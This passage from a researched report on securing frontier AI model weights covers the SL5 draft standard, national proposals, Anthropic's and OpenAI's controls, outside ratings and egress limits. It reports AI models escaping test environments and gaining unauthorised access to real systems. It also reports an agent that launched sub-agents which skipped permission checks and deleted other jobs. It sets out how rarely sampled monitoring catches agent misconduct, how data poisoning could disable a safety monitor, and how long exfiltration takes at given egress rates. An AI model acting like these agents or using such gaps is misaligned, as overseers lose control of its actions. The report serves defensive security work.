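The task force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but the standard does not oblige any lab to use it. Few companies would accept the burden of SL5 for today's products, but a company that decided it needed SL5 in an emergency could not build a shielded data centre in a few weeks. The plan is therefore to do the slow work early, so that a lab can switch to SL5 soon after choosing to. The project's own descriptions differ on how long the switch should take. The draft sets a target of six months, the institute's project page gives three to six months, and *Lisa Thiergart*, a staff biography from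 the Institute for Security and Technology, gives one to three.

In the 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. The guess was based on contact with the companies, which do not publish such ratings.

### Protecting a lab that automates its own research

The draft addresses attackers in the strongest of RAND's five classes. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it mainly for a lab close to fully automating AI research. They expect such a lab to gain more from using its best model for new research than from selling access to it, and a rival state would have strong reasons to steal the model or sabotage the project.

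The draft protects four kinds of asset:

- "covered models", which are the models that a lab decides need SL5 protection
- research and software that would help somebody else build a comparable model
- inputs, such as training data, which an attacker could use to corrupt a model
- outputs, which an attacker could use for distillation or to work out how the model was made

The draft standard covers more than RAND's 2024 report, which dealt mainly with the theft of weights. A lab that meets the standard also has to protect its research ideas, prevent tampering and keep its systems running.

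Thiergart and colleagues also worry that a model with goals of its own might act like a disloyal employee, sabotaging research or copying itself out of the building. Many defences against spies would also hinder such a model, but the first version of the standard has no measures specifically for this threat. In a talk, Thiergart said that no system could contain indefinitely an AI far more capable than people, though a strong one could give people time to find better solutions.

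### Building on a government catalogue

The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Many entries have blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one control calls for access vestibules, small rooms between two interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. The catalogue leaves the locations blank, and the SL5 draft specifies every entrance and exit of a secure area.

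Thiergart and colleagues chose this format because high-security organisations already use and trust the catalogue, those that follow it can adopt the additions more easily, and readers can see at once what SL5 changes.

The first version covers 43 controls from ten of the catalogue's families. It is deliberately incomplete because the task force began with the requirements that take longest to prepare. A full version would also include most of the controls in existing high-security frameworks, starting with the Defense Department's rules for classified cloud computing. Some entries give little detail, and ten of the 43 mostly refer the lab to an existing NIST guide on supply chains.

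The draft still has important gaps. For example, it requires a cap on the data leaving the machines that hold the weights but gives no figure, because the right cap depends on the size of the model. The lab's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that its buildings comply. Two labs could therefore both claim to follow the standard even if one were much better protected than the other. The draft lists the value of self-certification among its open questions.

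### The requirements that take longest

Under the draft, a lab at SL5 would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. It would keep the weights within this network in "Weight Enclaves", smaller isolated groups of machines that run only approved software. Offices and data centres in different cities could join the wider network through encrypted links, but each enclave must stay within one facility.

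The buildings need early planning because much of their protection goes into the walls. The draft borrows from the rules for rooms where US officials handle their most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that blocks sound and radio signals, and equipment smooths the power supply so that nobody can learn what the computers are doing from their electricity use. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones must stay outside, and windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them. The racks that hold the most sensitive machines need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

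Chips may take even longer. The draft calls for AI accelerators (the specialised chips that train and run models) that keep the weights hidden from the rest of the computer, refuse unauthorised code and resist physical tampering. Manufacturers have to design these features in before production starts, so labs need to ask for them years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in the commercial chips then available and do not know whether suitable ones will arrive in time.

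The standard sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a private version of the long questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. At the third level, employees must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, the lab also interviews them and their references, and they must give notice of travel. The fifth level is for custodians of the weights, who also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the lab. The lab screens custodians again every 13 months and staff at the lowest level every 18 months.

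A private company cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor them. Thiergart and colleagues say that labs may eventually need government help with this.

Supply-chain requirements cover equipment and data. A lab has to keep an inventory of its suppliers, test samples of its accelerators and inspect critical parts for signs of tampering. An encrypted link between two sites needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The lab also has to treat outside data as a possible means of attack, because an attacker can hide material in it that corrupts a model during training or hijacks it later.

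### A checkpoint inside the secure network

During training, a lab regularly saves copies of the model's current weights, called checkpoints. Following one checkpoint through a hypothetical SL5 lab shows how the requirements fit together.

The training data comes from outside. Staff first load it into a staging area physically separate from the lab's internal systems. Automated tools search it there for planted material, and people review what the tools flag. Meanwhile, an engineer writes the training program. The engineer cannot edit it inside the enclave, because the draft prohibits interactive coding there. The lab tests the finished program and adds a cryptographic signature, which the accelerators check before running the program.

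When the program saves the checkpoint, the accelerators encrypt it before any other part of the computer can read it. An intruder who controls the rest of the computer should therefore see only encrypted data. Someone who got around the encryption would still face the hardware-enforced cap on outgoing data.

A researcher in the lab's San Francisco office then notices the model behaving oddly. The office is also a shielded area on the secure network, so the researcher can send the model questions from there. Studying the model's internal activity takes longer, because the researcher has to write an analysis program, have it tested and signed, and run it inside the enclave. Because of the cap, the program may be able to send out only a summary of its results.

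Later, a second data centre needs the checkpoint. No network may connect the two enclaves directly, so the lab copies the file to an encrypted drive and transports the drive under guard. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, have to approve the transfer. When an accelerator fails and an outside technician comes to replace it, a custodian escorts the technician the whole time, and somebody logs everything the technician does.

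Finally, the lab wants to sell access to the model. The secure network has no publicly accessible parts, so the lab would have to put a copy on other servers, and a spy could target that copy instead. The standard therefore protects a model only while the lab keeps it for internal use. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart had asked whether a lab at SL5 could go on serving a model at all. The draft allows internal use but doesn't resolve most of the problem of protecting models that customers use.

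### What the draft leaves unsolved

Thiergart and colleagues put three questions first among those they could not settle: whether private vetting is good enough, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data, and whether any long-distance network link can be safe from the strongest states. The last matters for companies that spread one training run over several sites, because those sites need to exchange large amounts of data constantly. Carrying the data on drives instead might make such training impossible. One speculative idea in the draft is to synchronise the sites once a day with drives.

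Malicious data may be the hardest problem. The draft's strongest protection against theft is a tight cap on data leaving the enclave, which is feasible because useful results are usually much smaller than the weights. A lab cannot cap incoming data as tightly because training requires enormous amounts of it, so an attacker who cannot steal a model may try to corrupt it instead. If the lab trains a smaller model to monitor the main one for dangerous behaviour, corrupting the smaller model's training data could be enough to disable that safeguard.

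*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden behaviours that outsiders or insiders could plant in a model, argues for voluntary government standards that treat tampering as seriously as theft. Among other things, these standards would let a lab prove that the weights and instructions in use are the ones it approved. The paper cites the task force's work as a step towards such standards.

### Prototypes and adoption

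The task force has moved from writing to building mock versions of an SL5 data centre, and it plans to build a prototype with frontier labs during 2026, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a recruiting page from the research training programme MATS. Fellows would physically test components at the prototype site and develop methods for attacking it. The page also describes Security Level 5 as an organisation in its own right, with Thiergart as chief executive.

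Government standards staff have taken an interest in the draft. NIST's (2026) agenda for a two-day July workshop on data centre security includes a talk by Thiergart on the standard. Luis Cosio, another of its authors, presented AI705, a companion set of building requirements. In the same session as Thiergart, RAND presented a standard for SL3, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that works with AI companies, presented its own framework. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a separate NIST draft released that month, draws on experience with supercomputers. Labs may therefore end up choosing between several standards, and the SL5 draft has no official status.

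No lab appears to have announced adopting any requirement from the draft. MATS does not name the labs helping with the prototypes or say what they have contributed. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic found the work worth taking part in, but they do not set their companies' budgets alone. A signed order for shielded buildings, or a contract requiring a chip maker to add the security features, would be much stronger evidence that a company wants the option.

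### Nevo's national sprint

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, would give much of this work to the US government. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Nevo proposed a two-to-three-year national programme led by the White House. Like the task force, Nevo wanted to create the option of SL5 and leave the decision to use it for later.

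The essay assigns each job to an agency. The NSA would help develop better ways to audit AI companies' code and share them with the labs. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would work on tools that rewrite insecure software or prove mathematically that a program behaves as intended. The Commerce Department would trace where AI hardware and software come from. Every three months, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would use previously unknown software flaws, break-ins and deception to attack important AI systems, then require quick repairs.

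Nevo also proposes that the government build the data centres in stages. After a feasibility study, the Defense or Energy Department would set up small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones from scratch. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model found after training to need the highest protection. Full-scale centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and companies would help operate them, as they do at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

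The two plans differ most where a private company lacks the necessary powers. The task force's draft relies on private background checks and certification by the lab's own staff, while Nevo would involve agencies that can draw on secret intelligence and have experience breaking into well-defended systems. The equipment also differs, because government bodies and their contractors can buy a higher grade of encryption device than other companies can. But the labs know how their researchers work and can start without waiting for a White House programme.

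Nevo doubted that labs would do enough on their own. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model to exploit in a future war, the developer's profits might not suffer in peacetime. A lab that spent heavily on security could also fall behind competitors that did not. He noted that Google DeepMind's policy at the time called for only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI's policy promised no specific measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism much more likely.

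A shared standard could reduce the competitive problem if the leading labs agreed to apply it at the same point, such as when their models pass a certain test. Each lab would then accept the burden knowing that the others had accepted it too. The current draft lets each lab decide when to apply the standard, so the labs could use its text in such an agreement but would still have to reach one.

Later work supports Nevo's choice to begin with sites that only run models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that SL5 facilities for running trained models can be built now with proven technology, although in 2024 RAND had thought SL5 was not yet achievable. The new design has limited connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Research is harder to do in such a facility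 because researchers constantly change their software.

### Choosing SL5 in time

Nevo argues that having the option of SL5 does not slow AI progress. This seems largely right, because a lab can reserve a site or pay for chip research without changing how its researchers work. But the option protects nothing until the lab uses it, and a lab in a close race has good reasons to keep delaying doing so.

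Delay is especially risky because moving to SL5 does not undo an earlier theft. A lab that needs six months to switch therefore must decide at least six months before it creates a model that needs the protection, when it may not yet know how capable the model will be.

Six months seems long given Thiergart's own warning in the talk. Once AI automates most AI research, Thiergart said, a project that a rival sabotages might permanently lose its lead after a setback of months, weeks or even days. If progress is that fast, a lab should switch before automation is close, perhaps based on a forecast. It would then bear the burden of SL5 for longer, and for models that may turn out not to need it.

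### The cost to research

SL5 would add delays beyond the waits for approval that begin at SL3. A researcher might lose access for a day after a false alarm, or find that an experiment produces more data than the enclave may release. Colleagues in other teams might not be allowed to discuss their results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting research ideas to hurt productivity more than protecting weights, because it means restricting conversations, documents and travel. Their measures for the second-highest level include limiting remote work to approved fixed locations and banning AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. The SL5 standard also aims to protect research ideas, so it would bring some of the same losses in productivity.

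Safety research could suffer more than other work, even if the same rule applies to everyone. Many safety researchers look for flaws by testing the most capable model available, and some need to retrain it or examine its internal activity. As a hypothetical example, suppose an experiment normally takes one day but takes three if it needs direct access to the weights. A team that needs such access for 30 percent of its experiments would average 1.6 days per experiment and complete about 38 percent fewer of them. A safety team that needs it for 90 percent would average 2.8 days and complete about 64 percent fewer. Safety researchers who only need to question the model could still do so from outside the enclave.

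The task force responds that it designed the standard with productivity in mind. In 2025 Thiergart rejected several ordinary government practices for this reason, arguing that official clearances take too long, that many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and that strict compartments would reduce productivity too much. Thiergart also doubted that leading engineers would move to a remote desert site. The draft therefore uses private vetting and lets staff work from secure offices in cities. It also applies the strictest software rules only inside the enclaves. In the wider network, researchers can try new code quickly, and AI models can run their own experiments on confined machines.

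This division should help a lab whose researchers seldom need direct access to the weights. It helps less with research that changes how a model is trained, because the new training program has to run inside the enclave. Automation may make the wait for review longer. If AI models write thousands of programs a day and people have to check each one before it enters an enclave, the lab will need many more reviewers or have to trust AI models to review each other's code, which would give an attacker another system to corrupt.

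Nobody has published a measurement of how much SL5 would slow a lab. MATS lists a project for its fellows to measure researchers' productivity on an isolated network, but no results seem to be available yet. A useful test would compare similar teams doing the same work inside and outside a prototype, and would report the results for safety research separately. The task force would also need to show how well the prototype withstands experienced attackers, because slower research is worth accepting only if the weights are safer.

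Whether a lab ever uses the option could depend on how much it slows research. For example, a lab might have a six-month lead over its rivals, which it would lose entirely if one of them stole its model. If SL5 slowed its research by 20 percent, a year of SL5 would set it back 2.4 months. On commercial grounds alone, this would be worthwhile only if SL5 prevented a theft that otherwise had at least a 40 percent chance of happening that year. With a slowdown of 5 percent, a 10 percent chance would be enough. Both thresholds would be lower if the lab also counted the harm a stolen model could do to other people.

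## Security teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Labs may choose SL5 later, but for now their weights depend on defences their own security teams built against weaker attackers. Anthropic has published a fairly detailed account of its defences. OpenAI set out its plans in 2024, but much of what the public knows about its later measures comes from newspaper reports.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard

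Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy originally required the company to apply a specific level of protection, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), when a model reached each level of dangerous ability. A model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needs ASL-3 protection, which consists of one standard for preventing misuse by customers and another for preventing theft of the weights.

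Anthropic activated both standards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had not established that the model passed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out. It also wanted to practise using the new protections before they were definitely needed. Its earlier models had ASL-2 security, which aims to stop most opportunistic attackers and so resembles RAND's SL2.

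The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, such as sending the same malicious email to thousands of companies. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups that have state backing or comparable resources and can build new attacks from zero-days.

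Anthropic justified leaving these groups out by saying it expected further testing to confirm that Claude Opus 4 would not meaningfully increase the harm they could already do. This is plausible for weapons, because a state with its own weapons laboratories gains little from a model that helps novices. It is less convincing for other uses, because a state could use stolen weights to attack computer networks or speed up its own AI research. It could also pass the weights on to people who do need help with weapons.

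Among employees, the standard covers only "basic" insiders, who have no standing access to systems that process the weights and cannot request temporary access. Anyone who has such access, or can request it, is a "sophisticated" insider, whom the standard does not cover. It also excludes employees who work for a foreign state. The labels refer to access, not skill, so an engineer with no experience of theft is a sophisticated insider if the engineer can request temporary access.

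Anthropic added part of this exclusion on 14 May 2025, shortly before the activation. Until then, according to the policy's version log (Anthropic, 2026), the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and called this a minor revision.

Because of the change, a lab could meet the whole ASL-3 standard and still fall short of SL3 on RAND's scale. SL3 is supposed to stop an employee who has few resources but real access, which is roughly the position Linwei Ding was in at Google. Anthropic's controls do restrain employees with access to the weights, but the standard does not require the company to show that the controls would stop one.

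### Two-party authorization and other controls

Anthropic's security team began by listing six kinds of attack. An attacker might take over an employee's laptop or phone, tamper with a supplier's software, break into an office or coerce someone who works there, attack the company's cloud systems, extend limited access they already have, or copy the model weights out of the company's systems. The team then added more than 100 security controls, most of which are common practice at organisations that take security seriously.

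Anyone who needs the weights must go through two-party authorization. They identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and wait for a second person to grant permission, which expires automatically. A thief who has taken over one employee's account therefore also has to deceive or control someone else.

The rule is less effective against an employee with a believable reason. Suppose colleagues would refuse nine in ten requests from a hijacked account, because the timing or wording seems odd, but only one in five dishonest requests from an engineer whose job regularly involves the weights. The engineer would then have a four-in-five chance of succeeding on the first attempt. The system would still record who asked, who approved and when. That record might deter the engineer and would help investigators, but it would not recover stolen weights.

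Other controls make it harder for an attacker to reach the point of making a request. Company laptops run only approved programs, which blocks the simpler kinds of malware. Changes to the most important code need extra reviews and a cryptographic signature. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so engineers wait less. Anthropic also introduced egress limits, which cap the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights, though it called the first version preliminary.

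To detect intruders who get through, the security team collects records from many systems in one place, where software scans them for unusual activity. The team also sets traps, and its 2024 plans included using fake model weights as bait. The plans also included regular searches of the offices for hidden listening devices, and research tools that let staff work on a model without direct access to its weights.

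Under the standard, 5 to 10 percent of employees are expected to work in security or closely related roles, and 5.2 percent did when Anthropic activated it. At a company of 1,000 people, that would be 52, about half the number of specialists in what RAND describes as a standard state operation. The comparison gives an idea of how many people a state could commit to one target, though defenders don't need to match attackers one for one.

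Outside auditors reviewed the initial design and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also planned audits of how well the controls work in practice, including simulated attacks by expert hackers. Its list of remaining tasks began with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses", so some people or systems were not yet following all the rules. An attacker needs only one exception, so knowing how many there were would help a lot in judging how well the controls protect the weights, but the activation report does not give the number.

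### From required standards to published reports

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out goals for the company's safety work, and Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from all of its released models. A revision in April clarified that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy does not require it to. Another revision later that month allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

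Regular reports are more useful than a single announcement for judging Anthropic's security, because they can show what went wrong after a control came into use. However, Anthropic writes them itself. The AI commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested an outside review of the August 2026 report.

### The security push of spring 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the team had concluded the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Claude Mythos Preview, the company's newest model, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Employees had begun to use AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, on a scale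 that the existing monitoring could not handle, and new computing infrastructure was arriving quickly.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers switched from training models to working on security and safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

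Anthropic has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Its computing clusters block outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it, and internal services must authenticate each other before exchanging data. Anthropic also retired old configurations and services that several teams shared, and improved its monitoring of each machine.

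For a few months, Anthropic's security team had the kind of authority over other departments that RAND asks for at SL4, and the company accepted real delays to its products. It is harder to tell how much authority the team keeps when a product deadline conflicts with a security improvement and there is no emergency.

Anthropic also lists two new dangers from AI models: its own models might break out of its systems, and someone might use a model, whether Anthropic's or another company's, to break in. In July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic was testing the models' hacking ability, with their safeguards off, in an outside partner's test environment that had been connected to the internet by mistake.

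Anthropic said its internal security had not contributed to these incidents, but admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence in such tests and that the spring effort had missed the incidents. OpenAI had already disclosed that its models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. A model that can find such a flaw while running inside a lab is hard to stop, because it is already past many of the defences that keep outsiders away from the weights.

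### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, includes an appendix on the security of model weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the cybersecurity blog rud.is, ASL-3 protection is still aimed at criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using new combinations of zero-days, remain "explicitly out of scope", in the blog's words. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop such attackers.

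The appendix lists ten controls. Several, such as two-party authorization and egress limits, date from 2025. Others have since become more specific. For example, people and programs with privileged access to the company's cloud systems must re-authenticate every hour, and the systems reject sensitive commands from unapproved locations. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six. It has good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but outside readers cannot tell whether a control such as two-party authorization protects every copy of the weights or only most of them.

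Anthropic expects protecting model weights to become harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computing capacity from different providers, some of which have better security than others. Models are also improving faster than defences, which makes attackers more capable. Finally, as the company checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, people who want its models without safeguards have more reason to steal the weights. A lab that improves its protection against distillation may therefore need better protection for its weights, even if its models have not changed.

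The report also describes an accident that shows how an AI agent can get around controls designed for people. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not recording this employee's AI use or checking it automatically. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. The company found out because the jobs had disappeared.

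Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all uses of sensitive clusters. An agent that copied something instead of deleting it might have left no visible sign.

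Where Anthropic monitors its internal AI use, it often checks only a sample. A second AI model reviews 25 percent of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but 0.2 percent of some other traffic in which models use tools. If an agent's misconduct appears in ten actions and each action is sampled independently, the chance that the monitor reviews at least one of them is about 94 percent (1 − 0.75¹⁰) at the 25 percent rate. At the 0.2 percent rate, the chance is about 2 percent, and it would be about 18 percent even with 100 such actions. The monitor may also fail to recognise misconduct in the actions it reviews.

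A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. A test by a skilled outsider is more useful evidence than a list of controls. The report also covers a case in April in which contractors used several models without authorisation but obtained no weights.

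### The delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect its weights better and to improve alignment, or how reliably a model behaves as its developer intends. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the delay and other measures as voluntary first steps towards laws that would apply to all frontier labs.

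Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports, citing the essay, that no security incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The delay could last longer if the company is not satisfied in January, and smaller research projects continue in the meantime, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

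News coverage often treated the measures as one safety package, but only some of them protect weights.

| Measure | Effect on the security of weights and research | Effect on alignment or misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training starts at least six weeks later | Time to strengthen defences | Time to improve alignment |
| Technical staff change jobs | Some work on security | Others work on alignment, monitoring and safeguards |
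| The most sensitive models run on restricted clusters | Weights and research methods become harder to steal | None directly |
| Over 18,000 internal security issues fixed | Intruders have fewer flaws to use | None directly |
| In-house programs replace outside software | Fewer suppliers to trust | None directly |
| Better training environments and data | None directly | Models should learn less bad behaviour |
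| Some models wait longer for general release | None directly | Time to improve the detection of misuse |

The restricted clusters may prove the most important of these for security. Anthropic uses them to train and run its most sensitive models, and it plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. The ASL-3 standard covers only weights, so the move would extend strict protection to the ideas behind them. It would also subject more researchers to restrictions that slow their work.

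The figure of 18,000 is harder to interpret because it doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many an attacker could have used to reach the weights. Amodei wrote that the number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* agreed, citing higher numbers from other companies that had searched their software with Mythos.

The remaining flaws matter more than the ones Anthropic fixed, because an attacker might need only a few. If the search found 95 percent of all flaws, about 950 would be left. Attackers can also use AI tools to find flaws, so a company that searches less often than they do could fall behind again. Anthropic's advantage is that it can search its own code with its strongest models before anyone outside the company can use them.

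Software that thousands of companies use is an attractive target because an attacker who corrupts it may get into all of them. Writing a private replacement removes that route, and Claude makes doing so much cheaper. However, many people have examined and attacked the popular software over the years, and the replacement hasn't been tested that way. If the same model writes and checks the new program, it may overlook its own mistakes.

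Outsiders can do little to verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic had disclosed the delay earlier, in the October documents for its stock market listing, which said it had put off pre-training for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. The commentary accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement to investors carries legal risks. The reason given in the documents also suggests that security was a large part of the original motive.

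How much Anthropic would sacrifice by waiting six weeks depends on the competitor. Amodei said that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A six-week delay would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead over an American rival three months behind, but about 12 to 23 percent of its lead over a Chinese lab. A theft could remove the whole lead at once, so the delay could be commercially worthwhile if it prevents one.

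Ladish and Heim expected good security to let a lab slow down, but Anthropic has slowed down to improve its security. This is evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up time for security without an agreement with its rivals, though it is only one case and the delay was a few weeks.

### OpenAI's plans and its later controls

In May 2024 OpenAI proposed six security measures for the infrastructure behind advanced AI:

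- chips that prove they are genuine and authorised before they can decrypt a model's weights
- networks that can separate sensitive work from the internet and from other customers of the same data centre
- stronger physical protection of data centres, such as equipment that reveals tampering and can shut down remotely
- audits and security standards designed for AI systems
- AI tools that help defenders to search through large numbers of security alerts
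- several overlapping defences and continued research, since any single control may fail

These were mostly goals for the company and its industry, and some needed technology that did not yet exist. They were similar to the hardware protection that RAND recommended for SL4 later that month, but OpenAI gave no dates for meeting them.

OpenAI also brought in people with experience defending against states. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA, joined its board in 2024. That October, the company hired Dane Stuckey as chief information security officer. He had held the same position at Palantir, which sells software to the American military and intelligence agencies.

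The Financial Times described OpenAI's newer controls in July 2025. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site Babel, OpenAI had begun tightening access in its San Francisco offices in summer 2024. Under a policy called information tenting, only the people working on a new algorithm could learn about it. When OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the code name Strawberry, employees had to check that a colleague was also in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared office space.

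By then OpenAI also kept much of its technology on computers with no connection to the internet or other networks. Some rooms opened only with a fingerprint. To protect the weights, OpenAI blocked all internet connections except those it had specifically approved. Anthropic reported a similar rule for its own clusters in 2026.

OpenAI sped up these changes after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models and added separate measures against distillation, but it also seems to have decided to spend more on overall security as a result.

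Information tenting mainly protects algorithmic secrets, but it also keeps people from learning about mistakes that another team has already made. Stricter rules about whom to trust can harm employees. The same Financial Times story mentioned worries about growing xenophobia at American technology companies, where many skilled employees are of Asian origin. A lab that treats people as suspects because of their background could lose some of its best staff and would still miss spies who don't fit the stereotype.

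The measures the newspaper described match parts of the 2024 plan, mainly the isolated networks and physical protection. Babel's summary does not cover chips that keep the weights encrypted, which is OpenAI's most technically demanding goal, so its progress there is unclear.

### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately replied to the agency, according to Daily Sabah.

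Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, supported the lower estimate. Rosen said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that defending against a state like China takes much more (The Free Press Journal, 2026). Rosen recommends that the labs separate their systems from outside networks, check their suppliers more strictly and limit what employees can see, and expects these changes to slow their research.

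Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the newspaper that the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to do" it. Rosen and Neuberger both have experience with these attackers, which many security specialists lack. But they were giving expert opinions, and the press accounts include no test results.

In response, Anthropic said that defending against advanced state attackers required more investment. It called protecting the most powerful models a national security issue that companies and governments have to deal with together. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to Proto Thema. Neither company claimed in its reply that it could stop a capable state, and Anthropic had already said in August that it could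 not.

### What an outside rating can show

The claim that neither lab has reached SL4 is well supported for Anthropic, which itself says it cannot stop sophisticated state attacks. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker, since it comes from the newspaper's sources and Rosen's judgement.

The claim that the labs are not fully at SL3 is less certain, but it is plausible for Anthropic because the ASL-3 standard does not cover threats from employees with access to the weights. Anthropic may exceed its standard in practice, since two-party authorization and reduced standing access both restrict these employees. Nobody outside the company can tell whether those controls are good enough without a test of them.

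A single number also doesn't show how a lab falls short. A lab could miss SL3 because of one unfinished control or because of twenty. It could also protect its main training cluster at SL4 while a forgotten copy of the weights, which an assessor might never learn about, sits on a machine at SL2. The levels are only a rough guide, so two careful assessors could reasonably rate the same lab differently.

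An assessor who works from public documents and interviews can find out which rules a company has, but not whether people follow them. The assessor may also mark a control as missing because the company keeps it secret. The press accounts do not identify the assessors or explain what they could inspect, so readers can't tell how likely these errors are.

Even an assessor with good access usually checks only a sample of a lab's controls. Suppose three of a lab's 100 controls don't work, and the assessor tests 30 at random. The chance of missing all three faults is (70 × 69 × 68) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98), or about 34 percent. A clean result would therefore be weak evidence that every control works, while one confirmed way to reach the weights would be enough to show that the lab has a serious problem.

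Ratings also go out of date. Anthropic was moving staff and restricting its clusters when the Financial Times story appeared, and the accounts give no dates for the assessments. A lab can become less secure without changing anything, because new models give attackers better tools. A rating describes a lab's defences, so it does not show how many states are trying to break in or whether one has succeeded.

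More regular access for outsiders could answer some of these questions. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts who are supposed to have nearly the same access as employees. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the labs have not given them quite that much so far, partly to protect their intellectual property. The companies have a point, because every evaluator is another person a spy could recruit. But to judge how well a lab protects its weights, an evaluator mainly needs the list of exceptions, the approval records and the results of simulated attacks, which a lab can show someone in a secure room.

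## Two technical barriers: egress limits and hardware protection

Some defences can protect model weights even after an attacker has broken into the servers that store them. An egress limit caps how fast data can leave, so copying the weights takes a long time because the files are very large. Hardware protections such as confidential computing keep the weights unreadable even on a machine the attacker controls. To build either defence, labs need people who understand both AI systems and security.

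### How long it takes to copy a model

The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the rate at which data can leave unnoticed:

time to copy = file size ÷ rate

A thief copying data out at 10 megabytes a second needs about 56 hours to take the 2-terabyte file of a model with a trillion weights. Compressing the file by a factor of 16 shrinks it to 125 gigabytes and cuts the time to about 3.5 hours. The lab would need to cap outbound data at about 4 kilobytes a second to make copying the compressed file take a year.

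| Rate at which data leaves | Full file (2 terabytes) | Compressed file (125 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 35 megabytes a second | 16 hours | 1 hour |
| 10 megabytes a second | 56 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 14 days |
| 4 kilobytes a second | 16 years | 1 year |

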